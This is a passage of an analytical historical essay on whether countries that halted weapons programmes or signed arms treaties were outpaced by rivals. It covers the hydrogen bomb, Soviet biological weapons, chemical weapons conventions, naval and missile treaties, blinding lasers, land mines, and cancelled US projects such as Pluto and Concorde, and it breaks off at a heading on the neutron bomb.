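Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a minority annex. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought other countries could very probably detect a test even without inspectors. Their proposal made restraint partly conditional, since the United States could respond if another country broke the pledge. The majority's position depended on atomic bombs being an adequate substitute.

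President Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950 to discuss the hydrogen bomb. By the usual account, he asked whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. His question was about Soviet ability, and nobody at the meeting had good evidence of what the Soviet Union was actually doing. The advisers also couldn't tell him how to build the bomb, because the design American scientists then had in mind turned out not to work.

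Truman's advisers were right about the Soviet Union. Papers and memoirs made public from around 1990 show that Soviet physicists had written a first report on a hydrogen bomb by the end of 1945. In 1948 the government set up a second group of theorists, including Andrei Sakharov, who that year proposed the "layer cake", a design with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. So the Soviet Union was working on a design more than a year before Truman decided to pursue the bomb.

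But American research helped to speed up the Soviet programme, whose existence then justified the American one. In the spring of 1948 Fuchs passed on information about early American work on a hydrogen bomb, and Soviet leaders expanded their own research that June. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman announced his decision, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to develop actual weapons.

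The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952 that yielded about 10 megatons. The Soviet Union tested Sakharov's "layer cake" design in August 1953, and it yielded about 0.4 megatons. Ord notes that the layer cake used fusion but got most of its power from fission, and dates the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb to a test in 1955. That bomb, like the American device, was a two-stage weapon, in which an atomic explosion compresses separate fusion fuel. The Soviet Union was therefore nine months or three years behind, depending on whether the layer cake counts as a hydrogen bomb.

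### Would delay have cost anything?

Sakharov, who later became the Soviet Union's most famous dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his circle already understood the potential of the hydrogen bomb and that nothing could have dissuaded them from developing it. He thought they would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness, and pressed on either way. His testimony is strong because he had worked inside the programme and had no reason to flatter Stalin, but he was a young physicist at the time and took no part in political decisions.

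Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited until after the 1953 Soviet test to start work on a large hydrogen bomb and still had one at about the same time as the Soviet Union, or not much later. In November 1952 the United States had tested a fission bomb of about half a megaton, slightly more powerful than the device in that Soviet test. It also had hundreds of atomic bombs in reserve, so it would have run little military risk while it waited.

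The historian and former presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy made a related case for a test ban. In 1952 he was secretary to a panel, chaired by Oppenheimer, that considered postponing the first hydrogen bomb test and offering the Soviet Union an agreement not to test such weapons. No country could rely on a hydrogen bomb without a full-scale test, and other countries could detect a test from its radioactive debris. If the Soviet Union had cheated, the United States could have resumed its own tests with its research intact. Officials rejected the idea shortly before the November test, so we don't know how the Soviet Union would have responded.

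York and Bundy can be right even if Sakharov was too. Making an offer that Stalin refused would have done little harm, and Stalin died in March 1953, before either side had a usable hydrogen bomb. York thought the American test might have helped Soviet scientists by proving that a multi-megaton bomb was possible, and perhaps through its fallout. But Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, later said his side had learned nothing useful from the debris. If he was right, an American delay might have slowed the Soviet Union very little. The claim that a rival would build it anyway is therefore probably true of the hydrogen bomb, though it did not mean the United States had to start in 1950.

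### Biological weapons: a treaty and a betrayal

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The country had run an offensive programme since the Second World War and could have continued. Nixon's advisers thought that germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use on a battlefield, and that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack. They also thought it dangerous to advertise a weapon that poorer countries could afford. They knew little about the Soviet programme, but their reasoning didn't depend on the Soviet Union stopping too.

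Britain had already proposed a ban, and the American decision made one much easier to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspections. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Trager says some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than others they had, which made monitoring seem less essential. The later chemical weapons ban has inspections because governments took chemical weapons more seriously.

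The Soviet Union co-sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three countries responsible for it, but at about the same time it greatly expanded its own weapons programme. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded Soviet leaders that the country was falling behind in molecular biology and that the new science could produce better weapons. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons alongside military laboratories. At its peak in the 1980s, the whole programme may have employed around 60,000 people. They worked on anthrax, plague, tularaemia, smallpox and Marburg virus, and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year if war came.

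In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. In the early 1990s an American-led team finally showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on the same day. So even a fatal leak in a large city didn't prove to other countries that the Soviet Union was cheating.

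Defectors provided much better evidence. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described work on plague. Kanatjan Alibekov, the organisation's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and later published a memoir as Ken Alibek. Also in 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty and ordered it to stop. A well-placed insider had revealed the programme 14 years after the treaty took effect, and Moscow admitted it after 17. In the formal models, detection delays like this make cheating attractive.

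### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating too?

Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick and that the United States had kept a secret programme. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found them abandoned or converted to other work. If Soviet leaders shared his belief, they may have thought they were matching a rival. Their breach of the treaty would then look more like the American effort to build an atomic bomb for fear that Germany was building one.

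American deception may have encouraged the Soviets. In the 1960s American intelligence fed the Soviet Union false information about nerve gas through an army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian, reported in 2000 that a similar operation had fed Moscow stories about a hidden American biological programme. Such operations can waste an enemy's money, but they also give the enemy reason to think its restraint would not be matched. In 1975 a Senate investigation gave Moscow another reason for suspicion when it revealed that CIA employees had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy it.

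The deception probably didn't cause the Soviet programme, which began in the 1920s and had large military sites before Nixon's announcement. Ovchinnikov's argument about falling behind in biology gave leaders a reason to expand it even if there was no American programme. The belief that the United States was cheating was also convenient for people whose careers depended on the work. Papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, an official in the Communist Party's Central Committee, show that by the late 1980s the authorities were preparing weapons sites and cover stories in case foreign inspectors came. These preparations prove that they knew they were breaking the treaty, but not what they thought in 1972. The full archives of the military programme remain closed, so the question is still open, but it seems most likely that some Soviet officials sincerely believed the United States was cheating and would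 have continued without that belief.

### What the betrayal cost

The claim that a rival would build anyway was literally true of biological weapons, since the United States stopped and the Soviet Union built more. Yet the United States did not restart its programme when it learned of the Soviet one. It still had its nuclear deterrent, and it continued defensive research on vaccines and detection. The Soviet arsenal also couldn't deter anyone, because the Soviet Union had to deny that it existed. The larger problem was the risk of an accident, a theft or Soviet use of the weapons in a war, and American stocks of anthrax would have done little to reduce that risk.

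Other countries cheated too, though on a smaller scale. In 1989 the CIA's director said that at least ten countries were working on biological weapons, but outsiders have confirmed only a few of these programmes in detail. Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. South Africa, a full member, ran a small programme in the 1980s that developed poisons and germs for assassinations. In its compliance report of April 2025, the US State Department judged that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes in violation of the treaty, and raised concerns about China and Iran. Russia denies having an offensive programme. These are one government's findings, and the treaty still has no inspectors to check them.

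Trager still thinks the treaty has probably made biological weapons less important. Scientists can't openly admit to working on them, and he notes that only Syria has recently claimed to have any. Some leaders have been willing to shock and intimidate their enemies and their own people, so he suspects the weapons would have been used more without the ban, though he accepts that nobody can be certain.

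### Telling a false alarm from a real rival

These three famous cases show that officials can overestimate or underestimate a rival even when they know what it is able to do, but they can't show how often such beliefs are correct. In 1942 Germany had excellent physicists but lacked the enormous factories that an atomic bomb also needed, and their absence was a useful sign long before the Alsos mission found any documents. A hydrogen bomb needed a test that other countries could detect. Biological weapons needed neither enormous factories nor a detectable test. A laboratory could develop them under the cover of a medical institute, and the production equipment looked much like that of a vaccine factory.

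The rival Americans feared most was also the one whose project they had the best chance of ruling out. They left the biological weapons treaty without inspections, although those weapons were the easiest to hide. They never offered a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, which would have required far less trust than the biological treaty did.

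## Weapons treaties compared with one another

Governments tried to limit poison gas, submarines and aerial bombing in the same decades, but in Europe during the Second World War only the limit on gas largely held. Comparing treaties from the same period, or on similar weapons, makes it easier to see why some lasted and others didn't.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Never built | Blinding lasers as a weapon in general service |
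| Built in secret | Soviet Novichok nerve agents; Syria's undeclared chemical weapons |
| Built late | New battleships after 1922; national missile defences after 1972; a new generation of intermediate-range missiles after 1987 |
| Built but not used | German nerve agents and Allied mustard gas, 1939–45 |
| Built without delay | Submarines; bombers; land mines and cluster munitions in countries that never joined the bans |

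### Gas from 1899 to 1925

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. No army had such shells yet. The American delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody could show the shells were inhumane before they existed.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Germany could claim that it had not broken the 1899 declaration because it had fired no projectile. CNAS blames the declaration's drafters for not banning gas in canisters. But a better text would probably not have helped for long, because both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the declaration clearly forbade. Britain had no comparable weapon ready in April 1915, but the German attack gave it a reason to build one, and it released its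 own chlorine five months later.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using chemical and biological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. In practice, they had promised only not to use gas first, and they kept stocks to deter enemies from using it. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used gas in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas.

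### Rules for submarines and bombers

A 1936 protocol required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships. They could not sink a merchant ship until they had put its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. But a submarine has no room for a merchant crew, and it loses its main protection when it surfaces to give a warning. Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to report submarines by radio, which was sensible self-defence but made each warning more dangerous for the submarine.

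On the first day of Britain's war with Germany, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* against orders, apparently because its captain mistook her for an armed ship. Germany relaxed its rules over the following months and had dropped them in the waters around Britain by August 1940. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal did not base Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the submarine rules, partly because the British and American navies had done much the same.

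The rules on bombing began in 1899 with a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, which Britain refused to ratify. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and opposed renewing the ban, while Britain now saw aircraft as a threat to its navy and supported renewal. That year's conference instead extended an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover attacks from the air. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and by 1918 all the main belligerents had bombed cities. In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules against bombing to terrorise civilians, but no government adopted the rules.

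When war began in 1939, Britain, France and Germany promised to spare civilians. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would bomb German cities in return, according to CNAS. In August 1940, German bombers hit central London by mistake at night. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Germany then began bombing London deliberately.

One mistake could end this restraint because both air forces were already attacking ports and factories near cities, and their bombing was too inaccurate to destroy a factory and spare the town around it. A British study in 1941 found that of the crews who reported attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it.

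### Why gas stayed in storage

Fear of retaliation can't fully explain why governments kept their gas in storage, because the same governments bombed each other's cities despite fearing retaliation for that too. One difference is that the rule on gas was much simpler. Any gas attack would have broken it, while an air force could describe a raid on a city as an attack on its docks.

In December 1943 German aircraft sank an American ship carrying mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The Allies had brought the bombs in case Germany used gas first, and the gas killed dozens of sailors and an unknown number of civilians. The accident did not start a chemical war. The comparison with London is imperfect, since the Allies knew that the gas was their own, but there were also no legal gas attacks that people could confuse it with.

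Gas was also less useful than bombers or submarines. Troops could protect themselves with masks, the wind could turn, and the German army depended on horses, which were harder to protect. Gas's low military value may explain the result as well as the simple rule does. CNAS suggests that complete bans on submarines and aircraft might have worked where limits did not. But Britain proposed abolishing submarines in 1921–22, and France refused. The United States proposed abolishing bombers in 1932, which failed partly because other governments thought airliners could replace them. Governments wrote complicated rules for these weapons because they wanted to keep them, so it is hard to separate the effect of a simple rule from that of low military value.

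Germany's nerve agents were much deadlier than any chemical weapon the Allies had. *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use* (Boczkowski, Popiel and colleagues, 2025) dates the German discovery of tabun to 1936 and of sarin to 1938. Germany then made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun. By the usual account, Hitler asked Otto Ambros, a chemist at IG Farben, in May 1943 what the Allies had. Ambros told him they could probably make nerve agents too, and in larger quantities, because the basic chemistry had appeared in scientific journals.

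Ambros was wrong that the Allies had nerve agents, but his reasoning was sound. British chemists had followed up published German work and in 1941 made DFP, a related but weaker poison. Boczkowski and colleagues report that a Soviet chemist made sarin in 1944 without German help. The Allies' mistaken belief in a German atomic bomb had encouraged them to build one, whereas Germany's mistaken belief in Allied nerve agents gave it a reason not to use its own. It's uncertain how much Ambros's answer mattered, because by 1943 the Allies could have dropped far more mustard gas on German cities than Germany could have dropped on theirs.

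### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which took effect in 1997, bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. A nerve agent plant can look much like a pesticide factory, and under Vaynman and Volpe's theory this similarity should make limits hard to verify.

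The Chemical Weapons Convention has done very well at eliminating declared stocks. By 7 July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared munition in Kentucky, the OPCW (2023) had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared. More than nine-tenths of this had belonged to Russia and the United States. Both missed the original 2007 deadline and the possible extension to 2012, and Russia finished in 2017. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the convention.

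Two rivals gave up enormous arsenals under inspection. Someone who assumed that the other side would always keep its weapons would not have predicted this. However, both rivals also had nuclear weapons and better conventional ones, so they could do without the weapons they gave up.

The inspectors have had much less success with weapons that members did not declare. In the 1970s, Soviet chemists began a programme called Foliant to develop new nerve agents, now widely known as Novichoks. Opravil, Pejchal and colleagues (2023), in *A-agents, misleadingly known as "Novichoks"*, write that the chemists wanted agents they could make from common industrial chemicals, to avoid making inspectors suspicious. The chemists also published work on weaker compounds from the programme as if it were pesticide research.

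Two Russian chemists, Vil Mirzayanov and Lev Fedorov, exposed the work in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992, four months before governments signed the convention. But members did not add Novichoks to the convention's lists of controlled chemicals until 2019. The convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but the lists determine much of what members must declare and what inspectors routinely check.

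By then an attacker had used a Novichok in England, putting it on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, in March 2018. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the same poison. A British public inquiry concluded that President Putin must have ordered the attack, according to Reuters' *Putin authorised 2018 Novichok poisoning of ex-Russian spy Skripal, UK inquiry says* (2025). The UK Government (2026) told the OPCW that in February 2026 Britain and four other European countries had also blamed Russia for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison with epibatidine, a different toxin. Russia denies both accusations. Inspections of stockpiles and factories could not reliably find the tiny amount of poison an assassin needs.

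### Syria and Ukraine

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had brought it close to an American strike. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and declared 26 sites. The OPCW has said it has reason to believe there were about 100 more sites, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

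Syrian forces also continued to use chlorine, which states are allowed to keep because it has so many civilian uses. In the fifth report of their series on Syria, investigators from the OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that an air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The cylinder landed about 300 metres from a hospital and injured 35 people named in the report and dozens of others.

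Other governments suspected Syria of cheating within about a year of its joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the main problem was disagreement about how to respond rather than slow detection. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018, while Russia protected Syria at the UN Security Council. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had done so to any member.

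The inspectors gained full access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Syria has since destroyed 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

In Ukraine, the accusations mostly concern a tear gas called CS. The convention lets police use it against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. In November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation, carried out with OPCW help, which concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a CS grenade on Ukrainian troops in September 2024. Ukraine counts 14,000 similar attacks during the war and says that soldiers needed medical care after 3,000 of them (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against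 Ukrainian troops*). The gas drives soldiers out of their trenches, where other weapons can hit them.

OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed that samples from the 2024 incident contained CS, but the organisation has not said who used it. Russia's representative called the accusations "absolutely groundless" and accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. The laboratory results are fairly convincing evidence for that single incident, but the figure of 14,000 is one belligerent's count, and nobody independent has checked most of the cases.

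If Ukraine is right, Russia has most often broken the convention's rules on chemicals that are legal in one setting and illegal in another, which resemble the old submarine rules. Other members have condemned Russia and voted for the fourth time in a row to keep it off the OPCW's executive council. Russia received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*. This loss of standing is real but small for a government fighting a major war.

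### A fifteen-year pause in battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning bigger battleships, and Japan's navy was taking almost a third of the national budget. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the naval powers to meet in Washington in November 1921. In his opening speech, he proposed that the three navies scrap 66 ships, built or under construction, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. The treaty signed in February 1922 kept most of this plan and limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of five navies.

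| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ship ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American total, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams and knew it would accept 60 per cent. The treaty had no inspections, which were hardly necessary for ships this large.

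The five countries also agreed to start almost no new battleships for ten years, and in 1930 Britain, Japan and the United States extended the pause to the end of 1936. The competition moved to smaller ships. The 1922 treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so navies built a new class of cruisers up to those limits. Talks on cruiser numbers failed in 1927 and succeeded in 1930. The United States and Japan also turned some of their unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which later proved more important than battleships.

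Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio, and as they gained influence the government turned against the limits. It gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and two years later the limits no longer applied to it. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. By then Britain and the United States had also started new battleships.

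The limits lasted just under fifteen years. A naval officer who predicted in 1921 that Japan would build bigger battleships whatever happened was eventually right, but the delay was still valuable. All three countries saved a great deal of money, and battleships built in the early 1920s would have been old by 1941. One disadvantage was that the United States had agreed not to fortify its bases in the Philippines and Guam, which Japan later captured. The treaty was in Japan's interest because the United States could have outbuilt it by much more than five to three. The pause ended when Japan's leaders stopped believing that the treaty benefited them.

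### Two missile treaties

The 1972 treaty on missile defence lasted thirty years, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted almost thirty-two. Both ended partly because of countries that were not party to them, as CNAS argues. The weapons the parties built afterwards help to show how much each treaty had restrained them.

The missile defence treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. They reduced this to one site each in 1974. Both sides thought that if one could defend itself against missiles, the other would build more missiles. The Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow, while the United States closed its only site in 1976 after a few months of operation.

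The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and began building a defence against small attacks. By 2017 it had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at a single site. The treaty did have some effect, because it had banned a defence of the whole country, and the United States also put other interceptors on ships. But the small number of long-range interceptors suggests that cost and technical difficulty explained much of the earlier restraint.

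The intermediate-range treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 and inspected each other's sites. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. It could do this so quickly because the treaty had never banned similar missiles on ships. In 2024 the United States sent a ground launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

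The INF Treaty restrained weapons that both militaries wanted. It is also the better example of a rival building anyway, because according to the United States, Russia tested a banned missile while the treaty was in force. But both countries had gone without such missiles for about two decades before that, and the Soviet Union had given up more than twice as many as the United States.

The United States detected violations of both treaties. In 1983, its satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the missile defence treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations, and agreed to dismantle the radar. Russia never admitted that its cruise missile broke the later treaty. Detecting a violation let the other side choose how to respond, but it could save the treaty only if the violator still wanted to keep it.

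### Blinding lasers

Armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs when Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1986. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross held meetings of experts and published a pamphlet comparing lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War.

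The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser called the Laser Countermeasure System, which was meant to disable enemy sights and could blind a person looking through them. In 1995 the Chinese manufacturer Norinco was advertising the ZM-87, a laser that it said could injure eyes from two to three kilometres away. The United States had resisted a ban on blinding lasers, but that year it changed its position and cancelled its laser. Governments adopted the ban in October 1995 as a protocol to an existing treaty on conventional weapons.

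The protocol bans using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not making or keeping them. Armies can still use lasers to dazzle people temporarily, find targets and damage sensors, even if this accidentally blinds someone. China reportedly made about 22 ZM-87s before production ended in 2000. No military has openly fielded a blinding laser since the ban, though armed forces have sometimes accused each other of harming people with lasers. In 2018, the United States said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured two American airmen, which China denied.

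Acting early was not enough to make the laser ban work. The delegates of 1899 also acted before anyone had used gas shells or dropped bombs from aircraft, and both rules failed. They had to guess how the technology would develop, so they wrote the rules around projectiles and balloons, and armies used other methods. CNAS argues that early bans work better when they define a weapon by its intended effect, as the laser protocol does. It also helped that armies could keep their dazzlers.

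An early rule that fails can still help governments agree on a later one. In 1868, 19 European states banned exploding bullets only in wars between themselves, which left Britain free to use them in its colonies. Britain later developed expanding "dum-dum" bullets, which the ban didn't cover because they didn't explode. Other governments cited the 1868 agreement in arguing against these bullets and banned them in 1899. Britain accepted the new ban in 1907, although some of its officers still wanted the bullets. Similarly, the governments that wrote the 1925 protocol could build on the 1899 prohibition on gas.

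### Land mines and cluster munitions

The campaign against antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them, took place at almost the same time as the one against lasers and involved some of the same organisations. It led to a complete ban in 1997. A ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed in 2008. But armies had relied on both weapons for decades, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

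The mine ban still influenced some countries outside it. The United States, which had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, did not supply them for another country's war until 2024, when it agreed to send some to Ukraine. But Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022, and both countries have fired cluster munitions.

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty in December 2025, Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine, which could not legally withdraw during a war, announced that it was suspending the treaty. All these countries border Russia or its ally Belarus. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and now planned to start making them again.

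These governments had given up mines without getting anything from Russia in return. That seemed a small sacrifice when they thought a Russian invasion was unlikely, and a much larger one after 2022. Their withdrawal supports the rival claim in one respect, since Russia kept its mines throughout. But we can infer little from it about what Russia would have done under a treaty that bound both sides, because Russia never joined one that banned antipersonnel mines outright.

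About 160 countries remain in the mine treaty, although most have no neighbour like Russia and so have less reason to leave. Norway borders Russia, but its government decided in 2025 to stay.

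## What others did when one country stopped alone

When a government cancels a technology on its own, its competitors have made no promises, unlike the countries in the mine treaty. What those competitors do next is therefore a more direct test of the claim that someone else will build it anyway. In each of these six cases, the United States stopped alone or tried to hold a technology back alone.

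| What the United States stopped | What others did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft (1961) | The Soviet Union flew a reactor, then gave up | Never built |
| Radiological weapons (1950s) | The Soviet Union tested prototypes, then gave up | Never built, except as prototypes |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missile (1964) | Russia reported a long test flight in 2025 | Built late |
| Neutron bomb (1978) | France and China tested one; the United States built hundreds from 1981 | Built but not used |
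| Supersonic airliner (1971) | Britain, France and the Soviet Union carried on | Built without delay |
| Exports of strong encryption (until 2000) | Foreign companies sold their own | Built without delay |

### The nuclear-powered cruise missile

In 1957 the United States began Project Pluto, an attempt to build a missile with a nuclear ramjet engine. In an ordinary ramjet, the missile's speed forces air into the engine, burning fuel heats the air, and the hot air rushes out of the back. Pluto used an unshielded nuclear reactor instead of fuel to heat the air. The missile was meant to fly near the ground at about three times the speed of sound and drop hydrogen bombs on one target after another. In May 1964 engineers ran the reactor at full power for about five minutes on a test stand in Nevada. The government cancelled the project on 1 July, after spending about $260 million.

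Pluto's engine had worked, so technical failure doesn't explain the decision to cancel it. By 1964 the United States had hundreds of long-range ballistic missiles, which were cheaper and could reach the Soviet Union in half an hour. Pluto would have exposed people under its flight path, including America's allies, to radiation and deafening noise, and nobody had found a safe place for a test flight. Risk was clearly part of the decision, as Maas argues in his Verfassungsblog essay. He also cites treaty commitments, but these can't explain the decision, because no treaty in 1964 banned such a missile.

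The Soviet Union also worked on nuclear-powered missiles, but both countries shelved them as too hazardous, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*. So the Soviet Union, the rival Pluto's supporters had in mind, didn't build one after the United States stopped.

Russia returned to the idea decades later, and in March 2018 President Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik. American intelligence and Western analysts estimated that only two of at least 13 tests by 2019 were even partly successful, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*. In August 2019 an explosion during work at a test range on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists and two other people. Russia never named the weapon, but the United States said it was Burevestnik.

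In October 2025 Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, reported that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed the flight, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus. Those figures give an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, which is roughly the speed of an airliner and about a quarter of the speed Pluto's designers intended.

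Gerasimov also said that testing was complete. But in May 2026 Putin said work on the missile was still "in the final stage", according to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*. In August, both of Russia's missile-tracking aircraft arrived at the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. An analyst told The Insider that this might mean another test was coming (*Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile*, 2026). Burevestnik was apparently not yet in service, 62 years after the United States cancelled Pluto.

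Russia eventually built a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, but the United States lost very little by not building one first, because Russia's ballistic missiles could already reach the same targets. TASS, a Russian state agency, says Russia began developing Burevestnik after the United States decided in December 2001 to leave the treaty on missile defence. If that is true, Russia was responding to American plans to build missile defences, not to the cancellation of Pluto.

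### Nuclear-powered aircraft

The US Air Force began work in 1946 on a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. The main difficulty was the weight of the shielding needed to protect the crew from the reactor. Between 1955 and 1957 a converted bomber made 47 flights with a working reactor on board, but its ordinary engines powered all of them.

Supporters of the US nuclear-powered aircraft programme relied heavily on the argument that a rival would build one anyway. In December 1958 the trade magazine *Aviation Week* wrongly reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear-powered bomber, and members of Congress demanded that the United States hurry. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, telling Congress that after about 15 years and $1 billion a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect.

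The Soviet Union did have a programme, but it was no further ahead than the American one. In the summer of 1961, after the American cancellation, it flew a converted Tu-95 bomber carrying a reactor, though the plane still flew on ordinary engines. The Soviet Union abandoned the programme later in the 1960s, and nobody has built a nuclear-powered aircraft since.

The cancellation saved the United States money, and its rival never got the bomber either. But neither country had found a way to make the aircraft useful, and missiles could do its job better. The case therefore counts against the prediction that a rival will build anyway, but it is poor evidence that a country can resist a technology that works.

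### Supersonic airliners

The United States decided to develop a supersonic airliner because others were already doing so. Britain and France had agreed in 1962 to build Concorde. President Kennedy announced an American programme in June 1963, a day after Pan Am revealed it had reserved some Concordes. President Nixon argued in 1969 that somebody would build supersonic airliners, so the only question was whether the world's passengers would fly in American ones.

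Congress nevertheless stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic boom and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Nixon was right about the rivals. The Soviet Tu-144 had first flown in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969, and neither programme stopped.

But the rivals gained almost nothing. Concorde cost more than £1 billion to develop, compared with a 1962 estimate of £150–170 million. Only 14 entered regular service, all with the British and French national airlines, and the last flew in 2003. The Tu-144 made 55 scheduled passenger flights, between November 1977 and June 1978. Meanwhile, Boeing sold large numbers of its subsonic 747. Stopping was clearly the better financial decision, even though rivals did build supersonic airliners.

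The American exit probably hurt Concorde's prospects. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying supersonically over its land, which ruled out supersonic coast-to-coast routes. Congress would have had more reason to resist such a ban if American airlines had been waiting for an American supersonic aircraft.

Britain's new government wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964, but the agreement with France had no clause that allowed either country to leave, and ministers feared that France would sue. An international agreement can thus also keep a project going after one partner no longer wants it.

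### The neutron bomb

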